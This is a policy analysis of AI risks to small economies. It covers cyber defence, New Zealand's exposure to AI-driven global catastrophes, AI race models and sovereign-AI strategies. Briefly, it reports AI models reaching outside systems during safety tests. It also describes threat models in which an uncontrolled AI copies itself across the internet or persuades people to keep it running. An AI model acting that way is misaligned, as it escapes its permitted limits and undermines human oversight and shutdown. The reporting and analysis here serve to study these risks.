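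A known software flaw can remain dangerous for years after a fix is available. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in 2017, two months after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. *The Cyber Security Shortages Holding Back Africa and the Global South*, an older article by the security software vendor Darktrace, reports that WannaCry was still hitting thousands of systems in Latin America years later, especially in Brazil, Ecuador and Chile. The article cites a shortage of IT staff and slow adoption of security standards. It also quotes a 2018 estimate of 7,000 certified security professionals in all of Africa, or about one for every 180,000 people.

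Larger countries can also build defences that smaller ones can't afford. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* describes Cyber Shield, a plan Britain is developing to use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses nationally. In spring 2026 the government announced £90 million for cyber defence, about £1.30 per person. A country of five million spending the same per person would have £6.5 million, but much of the cost, as with a domestic cloud, would not fall with population.

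Even well-funded defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to David Chismon, a senior NCSC official who considers autonomous defence systems too immature to rely on (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its own AI wrongly shuts down its network.

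### New Zealand and the Five Eyes warning

New Zealand is a small country with unusually good access to information about AI-assisted cyberattacks, because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In June the alliance warned that frontier AI would "fundamentally transform" attack and defence within months. Catriona Robinson, the head of New Zealand's cyber security agency, signed the statement. Her agency had issued guidance in May on the risks of AI agents. Some New Zealand organisations gained access to Mythos that month.

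The advice has been harder to put into practice. Insurance Business cites a government document from February 2026 in which 80% of private-sector experts said their organisations lacked basic security for operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and power switches. Early access to Mythos does little for a water company that has no one to repair the flaws Mythos finds.

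Insurance may also fail to cover the largest incidents. One broker told Insurance Business that insurers might bring back exclusions for attacks that hit many customers at once. A New Zealand company could then be insured against an attack on itself alone, but not against one that spreads through software it shares with thousands of others. A lawyer added that some policies define a hacker as a person, so it is unclear whether they cover an attack by an AI agent.

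### Accidents during safety tests

AI models have also entered outside systems without any criminal involved. According to Martin's September article, models from four companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means.

ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* reports an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute in which testers had not restricted AI agents' access to the open internet. It says human review and good security practice were critical in limiting the damage.

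In these cases the failure began with the developer or tester, who could have prevented it by isolating the test. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no say in how the test was set up, though good security could still protect them. Such an accident could reach a company in Wellington as easily as one in California, but American companies are probably more likely to be hit because so many of the world's connected systems are in the United States. The incidents are therefore good evidence that accidents at AI developers can harm outsiders, but they provide little evidence that smaller economies bear more than their share of the harm.

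### Good practice and joint defence

The NCSC believes that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. That includes installing updates quickly, removing old passwords and keys, and keeping systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. Current AI tools are also "noisy", meaning their activity is easy to detect, although the agency warns that this may change.

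None of these measures requires a frontier model, which is encouraging for smaller economies. But easy detection helps only if staff are monitoring alerts or the system can respond automatically. The FBI recommends setting up systems to block stolen passwords and isolate affected computers automatically, with staff reviewing the case afterwards. This automation may be more useful to a small office than access to Mythos.

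Countries can also share the work of cyber defence. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. *Cyber Threats in Latin America* makes a similar case for that region, but insists that countries also need stronger defences at home. Relying on an ally's models, however, is risky. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US export order of June 2026 cut off the EU's cyber security agency, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version of Mythos.

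Joint defence could reduce the fixed workload that burdens small administrations. If ten offices with the same software shared the 150 hours of checking, each would do 15 hours, plus any checks on programs that only it uses. An office that detected an attack could also warn the others immediately. The offices would have to trust each other with information about their weaknesses, and a leak from the shared team could expose all ten. Each office would still need someone to install the fixes.

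## New Zealand and catastrophes that begin abroad

New Zealand is a rich country of about five million people, some 2,000 km from its nearest large neighbour, Australia. None of its companies builds frontier models. The country is a useful case for studying the most severe AI risks, such as a war between the United States and China or the loss of human control over AI, because researchers disagree about how much its economy and location protect it.

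Kenny Ching, a business lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *New Zealand's AI advantage* that the country may be "structurally insulated from the worst of the AI shock". The catastrophe researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argue in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025) that a disaster on the other side of the world could still seriously harm New Zealand by cutting off supplies and weakening institutions.

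### Two different shocks

Ching expects automation to cause more trouble in service-heavy economies such as Singapore and Britain than in New Zealand. About 70% of New Zealand's exports come from farming, seafood and forestry, and many of its people work in aged care, plumbing and childcare, where AI can't yet replace manual work or empathy. Ching's view fits the finding that office work explains most of the difference in job exposure between countries. But the 70% is a share of exports, and most New Zealanders don't work on farms.

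Boyd and Wilson write about supplies, such as the imported fuel, fertiliser, seeds and machinery that New Zealand's farms need. If ships stopped coming, the industries that Ching counts as a strength would be among the first to suffer. Without diesel, tankers could no longer collect milk from dairy farms, which an AI model that drafts contracts doesn't threaten. AI could take over much of the work of an Auckland law firm, but the firm could carry on for weeks without diesel.

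Both arguments can be right, because Ching's evidence applies to AI changing the job market while trade continues. It gives no reason to expect safety if trade collapses. Boyd and Wilson agree that New Zealand's geography and natural resources leave it relatively well placed, but they see the loss of trade as its greatest weakness.

### Diesel, spare parts and medicines

The Middle East war of 2026 was a mild test of that weakness. It nearly stopped oil shipments from the Persian Gulf, and New Zealanders began to worry about diesel supplies. Fuel companies had to keep at least 21 days' worth of diesel in the country, according to an informal source, a March post by Scott3 in the local technology forum thread *2026 Fuel Prices & Security of Supply*.

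The government decided to add its own diesel reserve. It paid up to NZ$21.6 million to refurbish two storage tanks in Northland, and announced on June 8 that they were ready (*Government welcomes new diesel storage*, 2026). The first shipment had arrived by July 7 (Xinhua, *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks*, 2026). The reserve holds 550,000 barrels, about nine days of normal consumption (New Zealand Government, *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security*, 2026). In October the government extended the arrangement until August 2027.

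The tanks were ready a little over three months after the war began. If deliveries had stopped completely in March, the 21 days of diesel would have run out long before then. Deliveries continued, so the country had time to prepare, but it might not have that time in a larger war.

Together, the companies' minimum stock and the reserve would last 30 days at the normal rate of use. If the government limited diesel to farming, food transport and emergency services, and these used a fifth of the normal amount (an invented figure), they would last 150 days. That might be enough for a short war, but not for a breakdown in trade that lasts for years. Boyd and Wilson suggest making fuel from local canola, tallow or wood, which could continue as long as the crops and refineries did.

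A shortage of spare parts would take longer to show. Suppose a water company has 100 pumps, ten of which break each year, and 15 spares. It could replace every broken pump for 18 months. After that, it would lose ten a year. New Zealand has plenty of renewable energy, but its power grid and phone networks also rely on imported parts. *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), a government briefing by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the environment ministry, says the country can't afford to make advanced technology such as chips at home, as some wealthy nations are trying to do.

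Medicines are harder to store than diesel because hospitals need thousands of different products, many of which expire within a few years. The briefing mentions joint manufacturing with Australia and Pacific neighbours for essentials such as vaccines, and Boyd and Wilson also recommend working with Australia. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how long patients could manage without imports. A shared factory would help only while it could get ingredients, some of which might come from the countries in crisis.

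### A model of an AI race

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) describes how such a crisis could start. It assumes that countries fail to agree on limits to dangerous AI, and then reasons in four steps:

1. AI takes over most AI research, so the country with the best AI also improves fastest and its lead grows.
2. The leader can turn this lead into a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough military power to defeat everyone else.
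3. The superpowers expect this and race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.
4. The race ends in one of three ways. One power dominates the world, a power that is falling behind attacks and starts a major war, or humans lose control of the AI.

Middle powers can't win this race or stop it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but according to the paper, the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. New Zealand doesn't have even that temporary influence.

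A country could instead ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins the AI race, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The strategy succeeds only if the superpower wins, avoids a major war, keeps control of its AI and then respects the smaller country's independence. With invented chances of 50% for winning and 80% for each of the other conditions, it succeeds about one time in four (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26).

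New Zealand's choice of ally mainly affects the chances that its side wins and that it is treated well afterwards. Even if both were certain, backing an ally would succeed only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), because a war or a loss of control could still ruin everyone. New Zealand already leans towards one side as a member of the Five Eyes, although it relies heavily on trading partners in Asia.

### Would the superpowers race?

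According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but American talk of a race could provoke one. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify.

Racing may also be against a superpower's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that this depends mainly on how harmful a loss of control would be. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the winner gains 100, the loser loses 100, and each power has an even chance if both race. If either races, there is a 20% chance that humans lose control of the AI, which harms both equally and leaves no winner. The table gives one power's average result.

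| This power | The other power | If loss of control costs 200 | If loss of control costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Pauses | 40 | −120 |
| Pauses | Races | −120 | −280 |
| Races | Races | −40 | −200 |

When the harm from losing control is set at 200, racing is better whatever the other power does. When it is set at 1,000, a power should pause if the other pauses but still race if the other races. Fear of losing control is therefore not enough to prevent a race, because each power also has to trust that the other has stopped. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, likewise describes a problem of trust, and argues that the beliefs that motivate a race also make it self-defeating.

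### Would a lead be decisive?

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the gap in capabilities is what counts, so a week's head start would not by itself give the United States supremacy over China. A power six months ahead would have AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. The model's first step, in which AI speeds up AI research, therefore matters a great deal. Spying could undo much of the advantage. With monthly doubling, a rival that stole its way to within one month of the leader would reduce the gap from 64 times to two.

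A country with a large lead in AI might still be unable to defeat one with nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

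They also give reasons to doubt that the trailing power would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop the rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could be suicidal. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

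The model's three outcomes depend on these assumptions to different degrees. Lasting domination requires a decisive lead, while war requires only that one side fears such a lead, even mistakenly. Humans could lose control of a powerful enough AI without any race between countries, though a race would probably leave less time for safety work. If AI progress stalls before AI can automate its own research, the model has no firm prediction, but its listed dangers still include new weapons, mass manipulation and concentrated economic power.

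### How each catastrophe would reach New Zealand

New Zealand can do very little alone to make any of the three less likely. It can support international limits on AI, but the US and Chinese governments and a few companies make the decisions that matter most. New Zealand has more influence over how much damage a catastrophe would do.

| Catastrophe | Who is struck first | Main routes to New Zealand | Does distance help? |
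|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | The developer's country, or everyone at once | Computer networks, disease, lost supplies | Only if the failure is limited |
| War between major powers | The powers at war, and probably Taiwan | Lost trade and fuel, a colder climate | Yes, against the fighting but not the shortages |
| Lasting domination by one power | The defeated superpower | Control of technology, trade terms, military threats | Very little |

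Rendall and colleagues explain that an AI outside human control could harm people without hating them, by pursuing a goal that uses up resources people need. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to keep it running, and distance makes neither harder.

Wilson, Kerr and Boyd warn in *New government document on hazards* that AI could also cause several engineered pandemics at once. Being an island country is an advantage here, and New Zealand's border controls delayed the spread of COVID-19. Wilson and colleagues want the country to be able to close its borders quickly and to have protective equipment for workers who supply food and run the power grid. Even for natural diseases, the government's briefing cites modelling in which a highly infectious and deadly disease kills 375,000–450,000 New Zealanders, roughly 8% of the population, if nobody acts to limit it.

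Closed borders would keep infected travellers out of New Zealand, but the country would still need fuel and parts from places where the disease had stopped factories and ports. Closed borders would help little against an AI that had permanently taken over the rest of the world, because it would have plenty of time to reach New Zealand. Preparation is therefore most useful against a failure that people eventually contain. Boyd and Wilson recommend human oversight of critical systems, with "kill switches", and systems built in separate parts so that the parts don't all fail together.

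New Zealand is far from the most likely targets in a nuclear war, but smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the climate for years. This "nuclear winter" would reduce harvests. Boyd and Wilson concluded in an earlier research project that the main danger to New Zealand from a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere is this cooling combined with a long breakdown in trade, which would leave farm machinery without fuel.

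A food exporter that grows three times as much as its people eat could lose two-thirds of its harvest and still feed everyone, but only if farmers can plant and harvest and trucks can carry the food to the cities. Stored diesel, local fuel and hardier crops could therefore do more for New Zealand in a distant war than for a country under attack.

A power with overwhelming AI could dominate New Zealand without damaging anything there. Ships could keep arriving, but on terms set by that power, which the New Zealand government could not refuse. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says a smaller ally would have no recourse even if its protector violated its sovereignty. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 was a far milder use of control over AI.

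Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, warned that one state or organisation could use human-level AI to gain an unassailable advantage, and that AI surveillance could push even democracies towards totalitarianism. More trading partners and some domestic technology could help New Zealand resist ordinary pressure from a strong country, but they would offer little protection against a power that no other country could challenge.

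### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

All three outcomes sound like single, dramatic events. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" view and describes an "accumulative" alternative. In the accumulative view, many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, people who trust neither the news nor the government are less likely to follow instructions during a cyberattack.

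Diesel stocks illustrate how damage can build up from one crisis to the next. A country with 30 days of diesel can get through a 25-day supply interruption. If an earlier crisis has used up ten days' worth and nobody has replaced it, the same interruption leaves the country without diesel for five days, a shortage caused by both crises together.

In this kind of catastrophe, much of the damage happens inside each country, so distance offers little protection. But New Zealand could do more to prevent its own share of the damage, for example by keeping public institutions trustworthy and replenishing stocks after each crisis. Kasirzadeh's story also includes the job losses that Ching discusses. If New Zealand really is less exposed to them, it would enter a wider crisis in a stronger position, which is one way Ching's argument remains relevant to catastrophic risk.

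### No probabilities by country

No data show how likely any of these catastrophes is to strike a particular country. Geologists can use traces of past earthquakes to estimate that New Zealand's Alpine Fault has a 75% chance of rupturing within 50 years. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so researchers ask experts for their opinions.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments continued as they were. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers or states.

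These are averages of opinions, and the threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower than for the disasters above. A financial loss counts if it exceeds $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, and AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. They also judged which sectors were most vulnerable, but not which countries.

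New Zealand's risk depends on both how likely a catastrophe is and how likely its harm is to reach the country, so even a reliable global estimate would not be enough to determine it. The chance of harm reaching New Zealand differs by catastrophe. Suppose a war and lasting domination by one power were equally likely. If distance and food supplies halved the chance that the war severely harmed New Zealand but made no difference to domination, the country would face twice as much risk from domination as from war.

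### What the government's briefing covers

New Zealand's official list of national risks contains 14 hazards and 11 security threats. The November 2025 briefing covers only the hazards and concentrates on six: pandemics, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms. It discusses AI mostly as a tool for predicting and responding to disasters, though it also warns about reliance on a few chip companies and on trade.

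Wilson and colleagues responded to the August draft by naming four gaps: AI catastrophes, nuclear war, eruptions large enough to cool the world's climate, and the most extreme pandemics. A paragraph on very large eruptions was added, citing the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia, which caused famine in many parts of the world. The final version still left out AI catastrophes and nuclear war.

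Part of the reason is how the government sorts risks. It defines hazards as non-malicious and security threats as malicious, and puts disruption from AI among the threats, which it had discussed in a separate 2023 briefing. That fits a cyberattack, but humans could also lose control of AI by accident. The list's entry on new technologies gives AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation as examples, but not loss of control.

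A war between other countries also fits the list awkwardly. The armed conflict entry focuses on wars to which New Zealand decides to commit its own forces or other resources. A war over Taiwan that New Zealand stayed out of would appear mainly under trade disruption, which the list says an armed conflict could cause.

Boyd and Wilson want the government to include global catastrophes in its public risk planning, and to guarantee by law that people can get food, water, energy and other basics during one. They also propose an independent official, such as a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, because governments facing an election every few years tend to postpone such work. In their research with Kerr, 56–63% of New Zealanders supported such reforms.

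## Policy choices under different assumptions

A government that cannot build frontier AI still has to decide how far to rely on foreign models, what to keep as a backup and which countries to work with. The best choice depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how fast AI will improve. Most published advice is for middle powers, countries such as France, Japan or Canada that have substantial wealth or influence but are neither the United States nor China. Only some of that advice suits smaller countries, such as one with five million people.

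### Speed and the frontier premium

Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, base their advice on two variables. One is how fast the best AI systems improve. The other is the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable computers. Together they give four scenarios:

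| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

The speed of AI progress and the leader's advantage can increase together, since heavy spending on computing could raise both. A cheap model that is always six months behind is nearly as good as the best one if AI improves slowly, but much worse if it improves fast.

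Anton Leicht, a Carnegie researcher behind several of the proposals for middle powers, described another link, between automation and the value of a research lead, in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed. Suppose a company uses AI to find a better battery material three months before its rivals. If it needs 24 months to bring a battery to market, the lead matters little. If automation cuts that to six months, the lead is half a product cycle, and the company can use data from each battery to design the next one sooner.

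### Who gains and who loses

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one or a few companies develop very advanced systems that others can't easily copy. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect this if more computing power keeps producing large gains, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and developers stop rivals from using the advanced models' answers to train cheaper ones. American security agencies would then want to limit who can use the best systems. The order that suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026 was an early example of such a limit.

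The United States gains most in this scenario. Countries that supply something American AI companies need can bargain for access, but others may get only older models. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore advise some middle powers to make the United States reluctant to cut them off, either by securing a position in the supply chain or through some other form of interdependence.

In the other three scenarios, the likely gains and losses follow from the two variables. In Transform or Die, AI improves just as fast but cheap models keep up, so a firm in Manila can buy nearly the same AI as one in Boston. The US government has less to gain from restricting access. Countries that quickly reorganise their companies and ministries do well, while countries that sell office work abroad could lose jobs faster than they create new ones. Criminals get good models too, so cyber defence becomes more urgent.

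Leicht's advice on jobs fits this scenario best. He told Reed that making dismissals harder could backfire. As an illustration, he said unemployment might stay at 5% for a year or two, then rise to 15% when uncompetitive firms collapsed. He prefers flexible labour markets and would pay for the transition with corporate income tax, but this tax would raise little in a country where most of the profits from AI go to foreign companies.

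Tiered Access combines slow progress with a large premium. The United States has time to rank its customers, and it gives trusted allies and important suppliers better systems than everyone else. It tried something similar with a rule, since withdrawn, that let only a favoured group of countries import advanced chips in large numbers. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), Leicht compares the entry requirements with those for NATO allies that receive nuclear technology. A country would have to be hard to replace and show that it could secure its data centres, enforce export controls and prevent theft of the models.

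In Adopt for Advantage, AI is more like an ordinary technology. Many companies sell good models cheaply, and a country's gains depend on how well it uses them. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes this case for Britain and Canada, arguing that models nearly as good as the best ones are enough for most work in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping. The best policy is then to spend on training people, electricity and internet access. A government that had paid for its own frontier model would gain little from it. AI developers and their investors lose because they can't charge high prices, and chip exporters may lose orders.

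These scenarios leave out what the superpowers want. In the AI Frontiers article, Leicht contrasts a government that treats AI as a weapon and restricts it with one that treats AI like oil and wants to sell as much as possible. With a large premium, the second government's foreign customers would pay high prices but keep their access. In his mixed case, the United States restricts its models and China offers slightly weaker ones cheaply. A middle power that chose the Chinese models could regret it if the restricted ones later became essential for defence.

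The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also uses the speed of progress, but pairs it with whether one actor dominates AI development. The two pairs of variables can classify the same situation differently. For example, three American companies might compete closely with each other and still be far ahead of everyone else. A foreign buyer could then choose among three suppliers but would still depend on the US government.

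### Bargaining with scarce goods

Winter-Levy and colleagues consider leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, explains why this leverage might work. When AI lowers the cost of thinking, the other things production needs become more valuable. A model may design a new medicine, but someone still has to test it and build a factory to make it. He suggests investing in such bottlenecks, such as chipmaking equipment, robots, industrial data and factories.

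Leicht expects the United States to need its allies' factories in a contest with China. If AI tripled what any factory can produce, an ally whose factories used to add 100 units would add 300 and become more useful to Washington. The factories would keep their value even if AI fell short of expectations. He advises countries to negotiate early, because their terms will get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and to buy only enough computing power to run essential AI at home.

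This strategy assumes that the scarce good stays scarce and that the government can control its supply. The United States could use AI to build its own factories, and would have a strong incentive to do so if an ally threatened to withhold the good. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American AI companies is "a recipe for further capture". If German factories came to depend on American models, for instance, the United States could stop them by cutting off access, and Germany would be less able to retaliate.

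Caffarra's objection is strongest for a country with no other bargaining power. It is weaker for the Netherlands, because ASML's machines are hard to replace whichever AI models the Dutch use.

### Adapting foreign AI quickly

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should stop trying to build frontier AI and compete at adapting it to their economies and governments. The summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation leaves several difficult questions open, including which contracts and technical arrangements could guarantee access to frontier AI. Leicht and Ball also ask how a country can support its citizens when income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from countries that use AI to countries that build it.

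This is probably the cheapest of the proposals for middle powers, and it can raise output soon. It assumes that foreign AI stays available or that the premium stays small enough for a substitute to work. Leicht himself doubts the first condition, and predicts in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI will soon be "scarce and selective". *Import Imperatives* warns against assuming that AI will always be on sale somewhere, but also against concluding that a country must build its own.

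Forethought, a research organisation, suggests three ways for middle powers to protect their access to AI. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed use of the best models, buy shares in AI companies, or use so much AI that the companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off. All three give companies a reason to keep supplying a country, but the US government, not a company, ordered the cut-off in June 2026. Heavy use also increases a country's own losses if access ends.

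### A jointly built frontier model

Middle powers could also build a frontier model together. In the interview with Reed, Leicht estimated that this would cost Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea about $500 billion over four years, and he expected the cost to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay. If the members had 750 million people between them, $500 billion would come to about $670 per person, or $170 a year. Rich countries could afford that, but American companies are spending far more. Five of them expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it in AI infrastructure.

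Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, for several reasons. No finance ministry wants to borrow for a model with no clear customers. The project would need about three million advanced chips from Nvidia. Nvidia might welcome the sale, but the US government could block it. The US government could also deny the project's engineers the American AI systems that now do much of the programming at leading developers. Outside AI, it could raise tariffs or stop sharing intelligence with Europe about the war in Ukraine. The members could threaten to withhold ASML's machines in return, though a trade war would hurt them too.

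Leicht still calls this the only way to be certain of access to the best AI. He regards every other strategy as a bet, for example that cheap models will stay close behind the best ones or that countries will earn enough from using AI. He is right if the premium is large and Washington is willing to exploit it. Otherwise the members would have spent $500 billion to avoid a fairly small loss. And if one government held the computers, the others would depend on that government instead of the American one.

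### Alternatives in chosen layers

In Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Rediker proposes a middle course, "modular sovereignty". Countries would keep alternatives in the most important layers of AI, such as data, cloud services and industrial uses, and continue to buy American or Chinese products in the others. They would pool resources for work that needs scale, including large training runs, and keep control over how they use the results.

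Rediker sees the best opportunity in AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls the equipment as well as its price. Competing with China on price would be hopeless, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. But a regulator may refuse a Chinese control system in a power station however cheap it is.

The programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Rediker acknowledges that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. In July 2026, for example, the EU offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large AI computing centres, known as gigafactories.

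Pooled purchasing could make up part of the difference. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building works, so 0.5% of that would equal the full €10 billion. If they committed in advance to buy AI systems that met shared security standards, suppliers could borrow against those orders. Japan and South Korea could open their public contracts to European suppliers in return. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign companies, but they have exceptions for security.

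Rediker compares two European projects to show why the commitments must be binding. Airbus had a company to run it, money, and airlines that ordered its aircraft before they were built. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product. It never produced a serious competitor to the American cloud companies.

The proposal depends on buyers paying more for control for many years and on AI progressing slowly enough for new suppliers to catch up. Noetra, the Japanese project that Rediker would build on, plans a model for robots around 2030 and the use of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still interfere. In Chokepoint World, such a project might finish too late and still need an American licence.

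Large customers can also buy jointly to get better terms from existing AI companies. For example, ten countries that each provide 0.2% of a company's revenue together provide 2%, which may be enough to get a longer notice period or a promise that they can move their data elsewhere. But a contract would not stop the US government from issuing an order, and Washington could offer individual members better deals for leaving the group. The members also have some bargaining power with Washington. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads, and calls emerging economies and middle powers crucial partners.

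### Four versions of sovereign AI

Governments often call these plans sovereign AI, meaning national control over some or all of the computing, data and models a country uses. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches and rejects complete independence as unrealistic.

| Approach | Example | Main cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
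| Specialize in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands | Large investment before anyone knows which niches will last | The niche stays important and under national control |
| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Little freedom if the superpower's priorities change | That superpower stays willing and able to provide access |
| Share resources with other countries | European Union | Slow decisions and continued use of US suppliers | Members trust each other and keep their commitments |
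| Hedge by combining several countries' products | Japan, Singapore | Expert staff, extra complexity and suspicion from every side | The superpowers tolerate customers who buy from both |

A country can lose a specialised company when a foreign buyer acquires it. Chatham House cites DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million, and recommends laws that let governments block such sales. A small country may find these sales hard to block, because the founders could move abroad before they sell.

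The UAE got good terms for aligning with the United States because it had money, energy and a useful location. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a giant American data-centre project. Alignment can also bring physical danger, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE showed.

Countries may find it harder to hedge between the United States and China. Rediker describes a draft letter from the US State Department, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. According to the draft, countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to also cover a group of middle powers with no connection to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would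 send the letter.

### When a backup is worth its cost

Most of these proposals involve paying now to lose less later. Suppose a country relies on one foreign AI supplier. This costs nothing extra unless someone cuts off access, and then the country loses 10. A backup costs 2 whatever happens and reduces the loss from a cut-off to 4. If p is the chance of a cut-off, the average costs are:

supplier alone = 10p

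supplier and backup = 2 + 4p

The two options cost the same on average when 10p = 2 + 4p, which gives p = 1/3. The backup is cheaper on average when the chance of a cut-off is above 1/3.

| Chance of a cut-off | Supplier alone | Supplier and backup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 33.3% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The break-even chance is the cost of the backup divided by the loss it prevents, here 2 ÷ 6, or one in three. If two countries share the backup and each pays 1, the break-even chance falls to one in six.

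The chance of a cut-off and the cost of the backup must cover the same period. If a backup costs 2 and lasts five years, and the chance of a cut-off is 10% each year, the chance of at least one cut-off over the five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The backup is then worth buying, but a government that looked only at the 10% would reject it.

A large frontier premium makes a backup less valuable. In Chokepoint World, an open-weight backup might be so much weaker than the best models that a cut-off would still cause a loss of 8, compared with 10 without the backup. The backup, which costs 2, would then break even only if a cut-off were certain. Making a cut-off less likely would be a better use of the money. If spending 1.5 on supply-chain leverage reduced the chance of a cut-off from 50% to 20%, the average cost would be 1.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5, compared with 5 for doing nothing.

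Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, but a government only has to judge whether p is above or below the break-even point. It may decide to buy the backup even if p is below that point, for the same reason that people insure their houses. For a country whose hospitals would stop working, a loss of 10 is more than five times as bad as a loss of 2.

### Catastrophes that strike everyone

A second supplier does nothing against a catastrophe that harms every country regardless of which AI it uses. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such an event and it would cost the country 100. This adds 0.05 × 100 = 5 to the average cost of both options:

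supplier alone = 10p + 5

supplier and backup = 2 + 4p + 5

The extra 5 is the same on both sides, so the break-even point is still one third. The backup may be worth buying, but it does not reduce the larger risk. Loss of control over AI, a war between major powers and lasting domination by one power are roughly this kind of risk, though geography can reduce the harm from some of them.

A country can reduce its risk from an AI catastrophe only by making the catastrophe less likely or by preparing to live through it. In a simple example, the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. If stocks of food, fuel and spare parts cost 1 and cut that loss to 70, they would save 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average. The stocks would also help in an earthquake or a trade dispute.

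Reducing the danger at its source benefits any one country only a little, but the combined benefit to all countries is large. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of 100 countries 100 units, and a diplomatic campaign lowered its probability from 5% to 4.9%. Each country's expected loss would fall by 0.1 units, for a total of 10. A campaign that cost 3 units would be well worth it for the group, though no country would pay for it alone.

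*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a race in which no strategy available to a middle power is safe. This is an argument for a coalition that presses for international limits on dangerous AI. The coalition could offer to help verify an agreement or threaten to withhold chips and equipment. Withholding these goods would be expensive for the countries with the most leverage, such as Taiwan, because they depend heavily on selling them.

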